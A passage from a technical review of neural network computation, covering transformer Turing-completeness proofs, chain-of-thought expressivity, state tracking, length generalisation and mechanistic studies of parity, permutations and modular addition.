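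Van Gelder accepted that one object can be several systems at once, and he thought that which description best explains thinking was an empirical question. The sentiment networks give him some support, because their score is continuous and nothing in them looks like a symbol. But adding up a score is also an algorithm, which the network carries out by moving along a line of slow points.

Damaging one group of units in Driscoll and colleagues' networks often affected only the tasks that used that group's motif, even though any unit could connect to any other. It was therefore often possible to tell what a group contributed, which some supporters of the dynamical approach argue is difficult when everything in a system influences everything else.

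### Harder tasks and changing inputs

Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether their method would work on problems that require a network to keep track of more. Classifying reviews or requests is a practical task, but it may require the hidden state to store only a few numbers. The number of fixed points can also grow very quickly with the number of bits stored, from eight attractors for three bits to about a million for 20. Nobody could understand such a large network of attractors from a list of its fixed points without noticing that the bits are independent.

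Fixed points are also harder to use when inputs change, because a state that is fixed under one input may move under another. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a 2025 collection of simulated data and quality measures for models of neural activity, points out that fixed-point analysis works on the 15 tasks because their inputs stay constant within each phase. In a review, the input changes with every word. The sentiment study dealt with this by finding the fixed points for zero input and treating each word as a brief push, which works because the state is usually close to the line. Driscoll and colleagues warn that fixed points may not capture the dynamics when a network has to track something that changes continuously.

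It is also easier to show that two tasks share a motif than to show that they do not. If the fixed points jump as one task input changes into the other, they might still change smoothly along a different path between the two inputs, and nobody can check every path. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that newer measures, which compare dynamics without relying on fixed points, could help. The 2025 benchmark addresses a related problem, which is how to judge whether a model fitted to recorded activity has the right dynamics. Its data are simulated, so researchers can compare the model with the system that produced the data, which they cannot do for a brain.

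## Transformers and language models: what the proofs assume

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from one step to the next. A transformer language model has no such state and starts each pass from the text alone. (Implementations save some intermediate values to avoid repeating work, but the network could recompute them from the text.) The universality proofs for transformers therefore use the text as memory.

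### Writing down each step

Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. *Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter of course notes from 2024, explains a version of the proof for the kind of transformer used in current language models. Each token the transformer generates records one step of the machine (the symbol written, the direction the head moved and the new state) rather than the whole tape.

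To choose the next token, the network must determine which symbol is under the head. It adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, then finds the last token that records a write to that square. If there is none, it uses the input's symbol for that square, or a blank if the square lies beyond the input. It then applies the machine's rule for the current state and that symbol.

We can follow this with the adding machine from the first section. To add 0 and 0, the machine starts on the leftmost square of 101. If we number the squares from 0, the transformer generates these tokens:

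| Token | State | Square | Symbol there | What the token records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q1 | 0 | 1, from the input | write 0, go right, enter q2 |
| 2 | q2 | 1 | 0, from the input | write 1, go right, enter q3 |
| 3 | q3 | 2 | 1, from the input | write 1, go left, stay in q3 |
| 4 | q3 | 1 | 1, from token 2 | write 1, go left, stay in q3 |

The first three steps need only the input. Before the fourth, the moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is back at square 1. The input has a 0 there, but the machine has since replaced it with a 1, so the network has to find token 2 to get the current symbol.

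Attention searches by scoring every earlier token. If the head is now at square h and an earlier token records a write at square c, that token's score is c(2h − c). This equals h² for the right square and is at least 1 lower for any other. Here h is 1 and the first three tokens record writes at squares 0, 1 and 2, so their scores are 0, 1 and 0. At step 6 the head is at square 1 for the third time, and tokens 2 and 4 have the same score. A small bonus for later tokens, never more than 1/2, gives token 4 the highest score. Attention computes averages, so finding h requires a further layer to turn the average move into the total.

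The network of Pérez and colleagues has one layer that reads the input and three that generate tokens. For a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, it stores 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 numbers at each position, or about 30 for the adding machine. The weights depend on the machine's rules but not on the length of the input.

The proof makes two assumptions that real models don't satisfy. One is hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Real models use the softmax function, which gives each token a weight proportional to e raised to its score. With scores of 0, 1 and 0, softmax gives token 2 only 58% of the weight and each of the others 21%, so it blends the three records.

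The other assumption is unlimited precision, which the network needs to distinguish any number of positions. Without information about position, the output of this kind of transformer depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input, because attention averages over them. The strings *a* and *aa* have the same proportions, so the network can't tell whether the number of *a*s is even. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), the journal version of the proof, states that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete. A fixed number of digits allows only finitely many position codes, which amounts to using a larger alphabet, so the output again depends only on the proportions of that alphabet's symbols.

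In the lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (2024), Chiang, Rawski and colleagues call the statement "Transformers are Turing-complete" too informal and replace it with one that specifies hard attention, position encodings and intermediate steps.

### Answering in a single pass

A model that writes no intermediate steps must answer after one pass. Researchers study what one pass can do by comparing transformers with circuits. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a circuit as a loop-free arrangement of gates. Each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or majority, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

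The class TC⁰ contains the problems that families of circuits with majority gates can solve using a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. One such problem is deciding whether a string contains exactly two 1s. A majority gate with a few constant inputs added can test whether at least two bits are 1, and another can test whether at least three are. The answer is yes if the first gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The circuit needs the same few layers for a string of any length.

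A network could be given a map of one-way streets and asked whether a driver can get from one junction to another. The streets available at each junction depend on where the last street led. Nobody knows how to solve this problem for maps of every size with a constant number of layers, and most computer scientists believe it is impossible.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews earlier proofs that transformers answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, because they have a fixed number of layers and majority gates can imitate their averaging over many positions. If the usual conjectures hold, no such transformer can solve the street problem for all maps, simulate every finite automaton on strings of every length, or solve all systems of linear equations. Unlike a universality proof, this result applies to every trained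 member of the class. But it concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't establish how large a map has to be before a given model fails.

### How much written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how the power of transformers increases with the number of tokens they write before answering:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
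| About log n | Only problems that need a memory of about log n bits, which probably excludes the street problem |
| About n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs more memory than an amount proportional to n |
| About n² | The street problem as well |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

The results in the table come from two simulations. A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that reads an input of length n and writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The time is quadratic because each new token can attend to all the earlier ones. The constructions use hard attention and a small change to how the network normalises its internal values, and they allow precision to grow with the logarithm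 of the text's length.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers writing about r^1.01 tokens can solve problems that those writing about r cannot, for any reasonable number of steps r that is at least n. The two simulations alone give a much coarser result, in which the number of steps has to grow from t to t⁹. To sharpen it, they padded the inputs with meaningless symbols, which lengthen an input without making the problem harder. If r^1.01 steps were no better than r, padding would extend this to slightly larger allowances, one after another, until it contradicted the coarser result.

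The usual universality proof for Turing machines has one machine simulate others from their descriptions. Le and colleagues avoided this approach because they find it unclear what it would mean for one transformer to take another as input and simulate it, since a transformer consists of layers and learned weights rather than a readable table of rules. A transformer could do this indirectly by simulating a Turing machine that does the other transformer's arithmetic. The simulation would be correct, but it would explain no more about the other transformer than running that transformer directly does.

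### One deployed system or a growing family

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these proofs do not show that any model people use is universal. A deployed model has a fixed context window, the largest number of tokens it can process in one pass, and it stores numbers with a fixed number of digits. In their view, a proof that lets the window or the precision grow with the input is about a family of models, one for each input length, like a family of circuits. Only two of the papers they reviewed kept both fixed. They were motivated mainly by a 2024 blog post in which Akhlaghpour argued informally that many claims of Turing completeness for transformers have unstated problems.

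They describe a deployed system by three components, (T, D, C). T is the trained transformer, which turns the tokens in its window into probabilities for the next token. D is the decoding rule, which picks one token, for example the most probable. C is the context manager, which decides what to put in the window at each step and stores everything else. The power of the whole system depends heavily on C:

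| What the context manager does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a short summary when the window is full | At most what a machine with constant memory can |
| Keeps the text in a queue and adds one token per step | What a machine with memory proportional to the input can |
| Keeps the text in a queue and adds one or two tokens per step | Everything a Turing machine can |
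| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Runs Python programs | Everything a Turing machine can, whatever T is |

Several coding assistants summarise earlier text in the way the first row describes, which limits their memory. If a summary is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, then among any 50,001 different beginnings of a text, at least two must have the same summary, and the system treats them alike from then on. It therefore can't correctly check, for every text, whether the second half repeats the first. Longer summaries only raise the number of beginnings it can tell apart.

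When the text is treated as a queue, the window holds its first tokens. Each step deletes the first token and adds a new one at the end, so the text never gets longer than the input. Cui and colleagues proved that such a system can simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to its input, even with a window of two tokens. If some steps may add two tokens, the text can grow without limit.

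The system in the last row would be universal even if all the transformer's weights were set to zero, which is a good reason to be suspicious of an unqualified claim that an AI system is universal. The limit in the first row matters little in practice, as with recurrent networks with limited precision, because a window of 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contents.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the proofs. Kolaitis and Sengupta explicitly exclude context length from a transformer's parameters. They regard a transformer as able to process inputs of any length, as a finite automaton can, and call this a useful abstraction. In the proof by Pérez and colleagues, the weights are the same for every input length, so Cui and colleagues are a little harsh in calling the result a family of models. The same criticism would apply to Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network, whose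 weights also stay fixed while the number of digits it uses grows. But Cui and colleagues are right about deployed models, in which neither the number of digits nor the context window can grow.

### Low precision

Real models often round their internal values to 16 bits or fewer. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) constructed transformers that use softmax attention and still simulate Turing machines after such rounding. Earlier constructions would need ever larger weights to make softmax behave like hard attention, because the gap between the best score and the next shrinks as the text gets longer. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by writing each position in binary, with a separate unit for each digit. About 20 digits are enough to number a million tokens, and 30 to number a billion. The model's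 depth and width therefore must grow, but only logarithmically, with the length of the computation. They estimate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

Brösamle and Eckstein also let the model summarise: it writes down the current contents of the tape, discards the rest of its text and continues. The size of the model then depends on how much tape the computation uses rather than how long it takes. This is consistent with the theorem that summarising allows only constant memory, because Cui and colleagues keep the same model for every input, while Brösamle and Eckstein choose the model after setting a limit on the tape.

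A single set of weights may also be enough for softmax transformers. Brösamle and Eckstein know of one such proof, by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues, also from 2026. It requires a number of tokens that grows exponentially with the number of simulated steps, and precision that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Cui and colleagues classify this proof as one that scales the model. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list it with results for inputs of limited length. They consider it an open question whether a single softmax transformer with unlimited precision can be universal.

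### Long inputs and agents

Qiao and colleagues proved that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length. They also found a limit that holds with unlimited precision. In a softmax transformer with L layers, changing one token other than the last in a text of n tokens changes the final output by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the network. This bound approaches zero as the text gets longer, because softmax spreads its weight over all the tokens. Hard attention escapes the bound, since it can put its whole weight on one token however long the text is. In arithmetic, a single digit can change the answer, so no fixed softmax transformer can keep giving right answers by a constant margin of confidence as expressions get longer.

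The theorem places a useful limit on deep networks only when the text is far longer than any used in practice. With 30 layers, the expression (ln n)²⁹/n stays above 1 until the text has more than 10⁶² tokens.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that agents can be universal. Their agent calls a transformer repeatedly, stores the results in an external memory and uses simple tools to copy and replace text. They compared the agent with a single call to the model on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of 1 to 30 operations. The agent asked the model which operation to do next, asked it for the result, and wrote the result into the expression. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it was sometimes no better, and sometimes worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a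 mistake.

These gains are evidence that breaking up a calculation makes these models more reliable, but they give little support to the theorem, which separates agents from single models only when input length is unlimited. Thirty operations fit easily into one context window, where a single model could write out the same steps.

### A prompted language model

In 2023, Dale Schuurmans argued that an existing language model with an external memory is universal. According to Cui and colleagues, his evidence was an experiment in which a real model correctly carried out each single-step operation of a Turing-complete language. But an outside program used pattern matching to interpret the model's output. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini accept that this program performed part of the computation and set out to do without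 it.

Schuurmans and colleagues used a queue that adds one or two tokens at each step, called a Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang had studied in 1963. Each rule in a Lag system specifies what to add to the end when certain symbols are at the front. If every rule removes the first symbol and adds a copy of it to the end, ABC becomes BCA and then CAB. Every symbol therefore returns to the front repeatedly, so the system can reach any part of a stored tape. They translated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which depends on only two symbols.

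They then wrote a single prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and set the model to always choose the most probable token. With this prompt, the model applied each of the 2,027 rules correctly. This finite check is enough for computations of any length, because at each step the model receives only the prompt and two symbols, and the check covers every pair in the rule table. This assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, since one error could corrupt the rest of the computation.

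This result is stronger than the other proofs in that it concerns a trained network, with the weights that training produced, rather than one that a mathematician could build. But it requires running the model in an unusual way. Each new symbol goes to the end of the queue, which may be far from the symbols that determined it, whereas ordinary chat programs put each new token directly after the text the model has just read.

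Even so, the result explains almost nothing about the model's ordinary answers. Someone who asks the model for 17 + 25 doesn't give it 2,027 rules and a queue. To add with the Lag system, they would have to encode the procedure for adding in the starting queue, as they would in the starting row of Rule 110. The model would only look up rules, and a short program with the same table could replace it without changing any step of the addition. The experiment does provide evidence that the model can follow a long list of unfamiliar rules without a mistake. Schuurmans and colleagues had to test the model to learn this, because no theorem about transformers implies it.

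### What follows for disputes about ability

The theorem of Pérez and colleagues implies that if a person's reasoning follows a computable procedure, some transformer could carry it out, given enough precision and written steps. It would therefore be a mistake to claim that the architecture rules out some computable skill in principle. Some people also argue from Turing completeness that a large enough transformer could run any algorithm that people run. The theorem supports this only in part, because its proof keeps the network the same size while the text and the number of digits grow. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that training a larger network will produce the required weights.

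The experiment with Gemini supports the stronger claim that one existing model can execute any program somebody encodes for it, given the right context manager and enough time. The model doesn't have to know the program, so the experiment isn't evidence that it would use a suitable procedure when someone just asks it a question.

The results on fixed systems support a limit on what language models can compute without unbounded memory. A model that relies on short summaries can't compare texts of every length, and a model with fixed precision can't evaluate every arithmetic expression. Others argue from this kind of limit that language models cannot really reason or run general algorithms, but a person without paper is limited in the same way. An engineer can also remove the limit by changing only the context manager, so it is not a fixed limit on what the trained network can contribute. It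 also implies nothing about whether the model can add two 20-digit numbers.

The bounds on written steps are more informative about particular models. A transformer that may write only about n² tokens can't solve a problem for which every Turing machine needs about n⁵ steps, however it is trained, because a Turing machine could imitate the transformer in about n⁴ steps. This constrains models that have to answer briefly, but only on sufficiently long inputs, and a model may fail on much shorter ones for other reasons.

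Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether such theorems can guide practice. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search procedure that tries digits and backtracks. Models that summarised their progress reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the whole chain of thought failed once it became too long. Earlier theorems implied that greater numerical precision would help, and Brösamle and Eckstein's own implied that a larger model would. Going from 16 to 32 bits made hardly any difference, but larger models clearly did better on long texts. So a theorem with realistic assumptions about resources was a useful guide to trained networks, in one setting where the networks had been shown which procedure to follow. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that this isn't true everywhere. Their construction can recognise every regular language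 up to a chosen length, but transformers are hard to train on tasks that require simulating a finite automaton.

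## State tracking: what the architecture can express and what training finds

One of the simplest finite automata has only two states, yet transformers have trouble learning to imitate it on strings of every length. It decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a task known as parity. One way to do this is to keep a switch that starts at "even" and flips at every 1. Another is to count all the 1s and then test whether the total is odd. For the string 1011, the two procedures pass through these states:

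| Symbol read | Switch | Count |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | even | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 |
| 0 | odd | 1 |
| 1 | even | 2 |
| 1 | odd | 3 |

Both procedures answer "odd". The switch needs four rules, one for each pair of state and symbol, and they work on strings of any length. Counting also requires a test for odd totals, and if that test is a list that stops at 100, it doesn't cover 101. A network of ReLU units has the same problem. The right answer keeps alternating as the total rises, but the output of a fixed set of ReLU units can change direction only a limited number of times before it continues in a straight line.

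### Shortcuts to automata

A recurrent network can apply the switch's rules directly, because it updates its hidden state at every symbol. A transformer that used one layer for each update would need 100 layers for 100 symbols. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study how many layers a transformer needs. They define a shortcut as a way to reproduce all the automaton's states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the input length. They also look for shortcuts with reasonably narrow layers, since a wide enough network could memorise the answer to every input.

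The general construction by Liu and colleagues combines the symbols' effects on the state instead of following the state itself. In parity, a 1 flips the state between "even" and "odd", and a 0 leaves it alone. In 1011, the first pair, 10, amounts to a flip, and the second pair, 11, amounts to no change. Together they change the starting state, "even", to "odd". Each round of combining doubles the length of the stretches, so four symbols take two rounds and 100 take seven. This works for every finite automaton, and they proved that a transformer can do it with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

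A transformer can simulate many automata on inputs of any length with a fixed number of layers. These are the automata that can be built from counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that an input can reset. Parity takes one layer, which computes it by counting. Attention adds up the 1s, and the units that follow test whether the total is odd, though the number of units must grow with the input length. One exception is the automaton that tracks the order of five objects through any sequence of rearrangements. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer needs more layers to simulate it on longer inputs.

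These are again proofs that suitable weights exist. To find out what training produces, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. Training used at most a million sequences, so the networks could not have memorised all the possible ones. For every automaton, including the one for five objects, at least one network was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. These figures come from the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and some networks got worse as it continued.

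The parity networks made more mistakes when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, especially when a string had a number of 1s that had been rare in training. A random string of 100 symbols almost never contains 80 ones, for example. The number of 1s makes no difference to a switch, so this pattern suggests the networks were counting. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings, even when training had covered all the position numbers used in the test. A long short-term memory network, the recurrent design from the sentiment study, made no mistakes in either test.

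Transformers also generalised to longer strings when Liu and colleagues trained them to write down each state before computing the next and to attend mostly to recent text. So a transformer can follow the step-by-step procedure if it writes out its steps, but ordinary training on the answers alone had produced a different one.

Liu and colleagues found one close match between a trained network and the constructions in their proofs. The network was trained on an automaton that moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end. Some of its attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) located the nearest wall, as in the construction. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their networks work exactly like the constructions.

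### Two ways of tracking permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the mechanism more closely. They trained language models to follow a sequence of rearrangements, or permutations, of three or five objects and give the current order after each one. For example, if the order is ABC, swapping the first two objects gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Each training sequence had 100 rearrangements.

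Li and colleagues first worked out four algorithms a transformer might use and what each would look like inside the model. The model could follow the order one step at a time, compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, or combine neighbouring rearrangements as described above. In this associative algorithm, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ rearrangements after layer *l*. The fourth algorithm first finds the permutation's parity, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Two swaps lead from ABC to BCA, so BCA is even, as are ABC and CAB. Knowing the parity therefore rules out half of the six possible orders, and the model can use an associative procedure to choose among the rest.

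The models consistently showed signs of either the associative algorithm or the parity-first one. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking or of the procedure with a fixed number of layers, although that procedure exists for three objects.

One test that separated the two mechanisms used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. Li and colleagues ran a model on one sequence and copied some of its internal states into a run on the other, from the start of the sequence up to some position, at one layer. They then checked whether the output changed to the answer for the first sequence. In associative models, the stretch they had to copy grew exponentially with the depth of the layer, because information about the first rearrangement had moved further along the sequence. In parity-first models, copying states in the middle layers often produced an order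 with the wrong parity. Other tests gave the same division:

| Test | Associative models | Parity-first models |
|---|---|---|
| Can a simple classifier read the parity from internal states? | Never, or only at the last layer | Yes, from fairly early layers |
| Do early attention heads pick out odd permutations? | No | Yes |
| What improves first during training? | Parity and order improve together | Parity |
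| Where does accuracy fall below 98%? | At the same length for parity and order | At a greater length for parity than for order |

The associative models also tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. Knowing the mechanism is therefore useful, because models with similar scores at the training lengths can differ on longer ones. Li and colleagues warn that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm, so the real mechanisms may be more complicated.

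Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned, while the kind of model and its starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two mechanisms. Models from the Pythia family usually learned the associative mechanism if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-first mechanism if they started from random weights. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the result. Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned by training it on a different task first. Models first trained to predict only the parity then learned the parity-first mechanism, even Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Models first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with recurring topics always became associative. Training first on random symbols had no such effect.

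All these models belong to classes that can express both algorithms, so no one could have predicted the outcome from expressivity. It is not yet known whether language models use either algorithm to track situations described in ordinary text.

### Compiled and learned networks

Researchers can also study the gap between what a network can express and what it learns by building the intended algorithm into one copy and training another. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a programming language and a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. One of its programs computes parity with a switch. Each layer passes the result one position to the right, so 1011 takes three layers, and the same layer can repeat as often as the input requires.

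Shaw and colleagues also proved that if part of a program could be removed without changing any answer on the training examples, the compiled network has weights that can change freely without affecting those answers. In the counting procedure, for example, the rule for a total of 80 could be removed if no training string has that many 1s. Training on the intermediate steps does not determine those weights either, because the procedure never uses the rule on those strings.

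*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compares compiled and trained versions of graph neural networks using three algorithms. These networks store a list of numbers for each point, or node, of a graph and repeatedly update every node's list using information from its neighbours. Breadth-first search explores outwards from a starting node, visiting the nearest nodes first. Depth-first search follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. Bellman–Ford finds shortest paths by repeatedly updating the best known distance to every node.

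Breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford can update many nodes at the same time, whereas computer scientists suspect that depth-first search has to proceed one step at a time. The table gives the average accuracy on graphs larger than those used in training, with the best run in brackets:

| Training | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Bellman–Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% (99.7%) | 11.8% (21.0%) | 86.6% (92.2%) |
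| Breadth-first, one neighbour at a time | 92.9% (95.6%) | | |
| Depth-first, with simpler intermediate steps | | 11.7% (20.8%) | |
| No intermediate steps | 98.7% (100%) | 16.5% (20.6%) | 90.1% (91.8%) |

Standard training includes the algorithm's intermediate steps, and depth-first search has more of them, with more information in each. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore artificially lengthened the steps of breadth-first search and simplified those of depth-first search, but the difference in accuracy remained. On graphs of the sizes used in training, the networks reached about 99% accuracy on all three algorithms, so they could fit depth-first search but failed to generalise it.

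They also measured how faithfully the trained networks followed the intended algorithms. Their smallest compiled version of Bellman–Ford needs four numbers per node: the distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path, and the node's own label. The networks trained on Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search predicted the intermediate steps well only near the start, and their attention resembled that of the compiled versions only slightly, and only early on. Accuracy was generally not strongly related to faithfulness by these measures, so even a network that is nearly always right may be following a different procedure.

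Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that neural networks best learn algorithms that many processors working in parallel could finish in very few steps. They call this hypothesis preliminary, and it rests on only one sequential algorithm, depth-first search, and one kind of network, which updates every node at once. Depth-first search also requires the network to remember where to go back to, which may be hard to learn for reasons other than the algorithm being sequential. But results on parity also fit the hypothesis, since trained transformers behave more as if they were counting the 1s than as if they were flipping a bit at each 1.

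The compiled solutions were not always stable either. When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained them further, some moved away from the correct algorithm, depending on the order of the data. This partly answers whether further training would preserve a constructed procedure, which the software library for Turing machines left open.

### Theories of what networks can learn

A proof of universality would be more informative if it took learning into account. Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, require that a network be able to approximate a function and be learnable from a reasonable number of examples. They proved that transformers can approximate Turing machines in this sense, with the number of examples growing polynomially in the number of states and symbols and in the logarithm of the running time. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles that logarithm.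 The requirement rules out networks that rely on memorising answers with unlimited precision, but having enough examples does not ensure that an optimiser will find the right weights.

Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard, Turing-optimality, in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*. A Turing-optimal network learns about as well as any efficient learning algorithm that a short program can describe. Suppose each answer depends on the parity of some unknown subset of the input's bits. Ordinary training struggles to find the subset, but a short program can find it by solving a system of equations. They designed a network that provably learns to find the subset this way. The network reuses a small set of weights many times, so random starting weights have a fixed chance of encoding the right program. After enough restarts, one set of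 starting weights will encode it.

Here universality helps explain how a network could learn, because the reused weights can encode any short program. But the program comes from a lucky random start rather than gradual adjustment. Goel and colleagues also say the constants in their analysis are much too large for practical use.

A more practical question is which tasks transformers learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) connects this question to C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count how many earlier positions meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can decide whether a string contains more *a*s than *b*s. The paper analyses an idealised learner that sees all inputs up to some length and chooses, from a restricted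 set, the simplest transformer that fits them. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once the training inputs are long enough, the chosen transformer will also be right on longer ones.

C-RASP cannot express parity, because its programs can compare totals but cannot test whether a total is odd. This is consistent with the failures that Liu and colleagues observed, although a single layer can compute parity at any fixed length.

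Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that decides whether a finite automaton has a C-RASP program. They give two examples that look almost the same, one with strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and the other with strings built from *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers generalise to longer strings on only one of them.

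Counting explains the difference. Suppose a program keeps a running balance, the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s. With the blocks *ab* and *aabb*, the strings *aabba* and *abaab* both reach a balance of 1 three times, 2 once and 0 once. But either letter may follow *aabba*, while only *b* may follow *abaab*, so the network can't determine the automaton's state from these counts. By the criterion of Yang and colleagues, more elaborate C-RASP programs can't determine it either. With the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, counts are enough. When the balance is −1, the program only has to check whether it has been −1 exactly twice as often as −2. If so, the string is in the second half of a *bbaa* block, and otherwise it is in the first half.

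Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on up to 500. Networks stayed nearly perfect on the languages with C-RASP programs and soon failed on the others. The researchers reported the best of several successful runs and removed position information from the networks to match the theory, so ordinary training may be less reliable. Still, the theory gave a detailed prediction of what trained networks would do, while a proof of universality would not have predicted the result for any of the 125 languages.

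### From generalisation to mechanism

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, C-RASP programs that write out their steps still solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that limits transformers answering in a single pass. The Turing machine construction in the last section has to find the *latest* token that records a write to a square, and that search doesn't generalise under these conditions.

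Kraus and colleagues therefore changed what the model writes, giving every square of the tape its own label and recording only changes of value. A square that starts at 0 holds 1 exactly when it has changed from 0 to 1 more times than from 1 to 0, which the model can check by counting. With this format and an unlimited supply of labels, the theory's idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine.

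A similar trick works for parity without the labels. For 1011, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd". It stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. Small transformers trained on strings of up to 30 symbols generalised to 60 symbols with this format but did not with a more obvious one. So what a model learns can depend on how it writes out its steps.

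According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), the guarantees set no limit on how long the training inputs must be or how many examples are needed, and no general method can compute one for C-RASP as a whole. C-RASP can express bounded versions of parity, so the theory predicts that transformers will eventually learn them, but this might take an astronomical number of examples. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a limit that depends on the numerical precision and the number of attention heads, but only for a restricted class of C-RASP programs.

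A correct prediction about longer inputs also doesn't prove that the network runs the program in question. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* by translating small trained transformers into programs in a related language. The full translation is far too large to read, so they removed the parts that made little difference to the output and replaced the rest with simple operations where they could. They accepted a program only if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

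The method often translated networks that generalised to longer inputs into short, readable programs. One program identified the majority symbol by comparing how often each symbol occurred, and another checked brackets by counting them. The method found no such programs for networks that did not generalise. This is good evidence that the theory predicts something about the mechanism, at least in small networks and on artificial tasks. But the method can only find programs built from its own operations, so the networks it failed to translate might still have an organised mechanism of another kind.

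The permutation task, for example, has no C-RASP program, so the theory predicts that transformers will fail on long enough sequences, and the models that Li and colleagues trained did. On the sequence lengths they could handle, those models used one of two recognisable procedures, and the theory does not predict which. Even someone who knew the architecture and the training task could have predicted a GPT-2 model's procedure correctly only about half the time at best.

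## Addition: one function computed in several ways

Addition modulo n adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls this a canonical problem for studying how networks learn. Like the permutation models in the last section, networks trained on it can reach full accuracy by different procedures. For modular addition, researchers have written these procedures as formulas and compared them with the networks' internal values.

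### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a network could store all the answers. Theirs did something similar at first, when it perfectly answered the 30% of questions it was trained on but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The same architecture can therefore express both a solution that works mainly on the training questions and one that works on new questions too.

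The final network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then adds the angles of the two inputs by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

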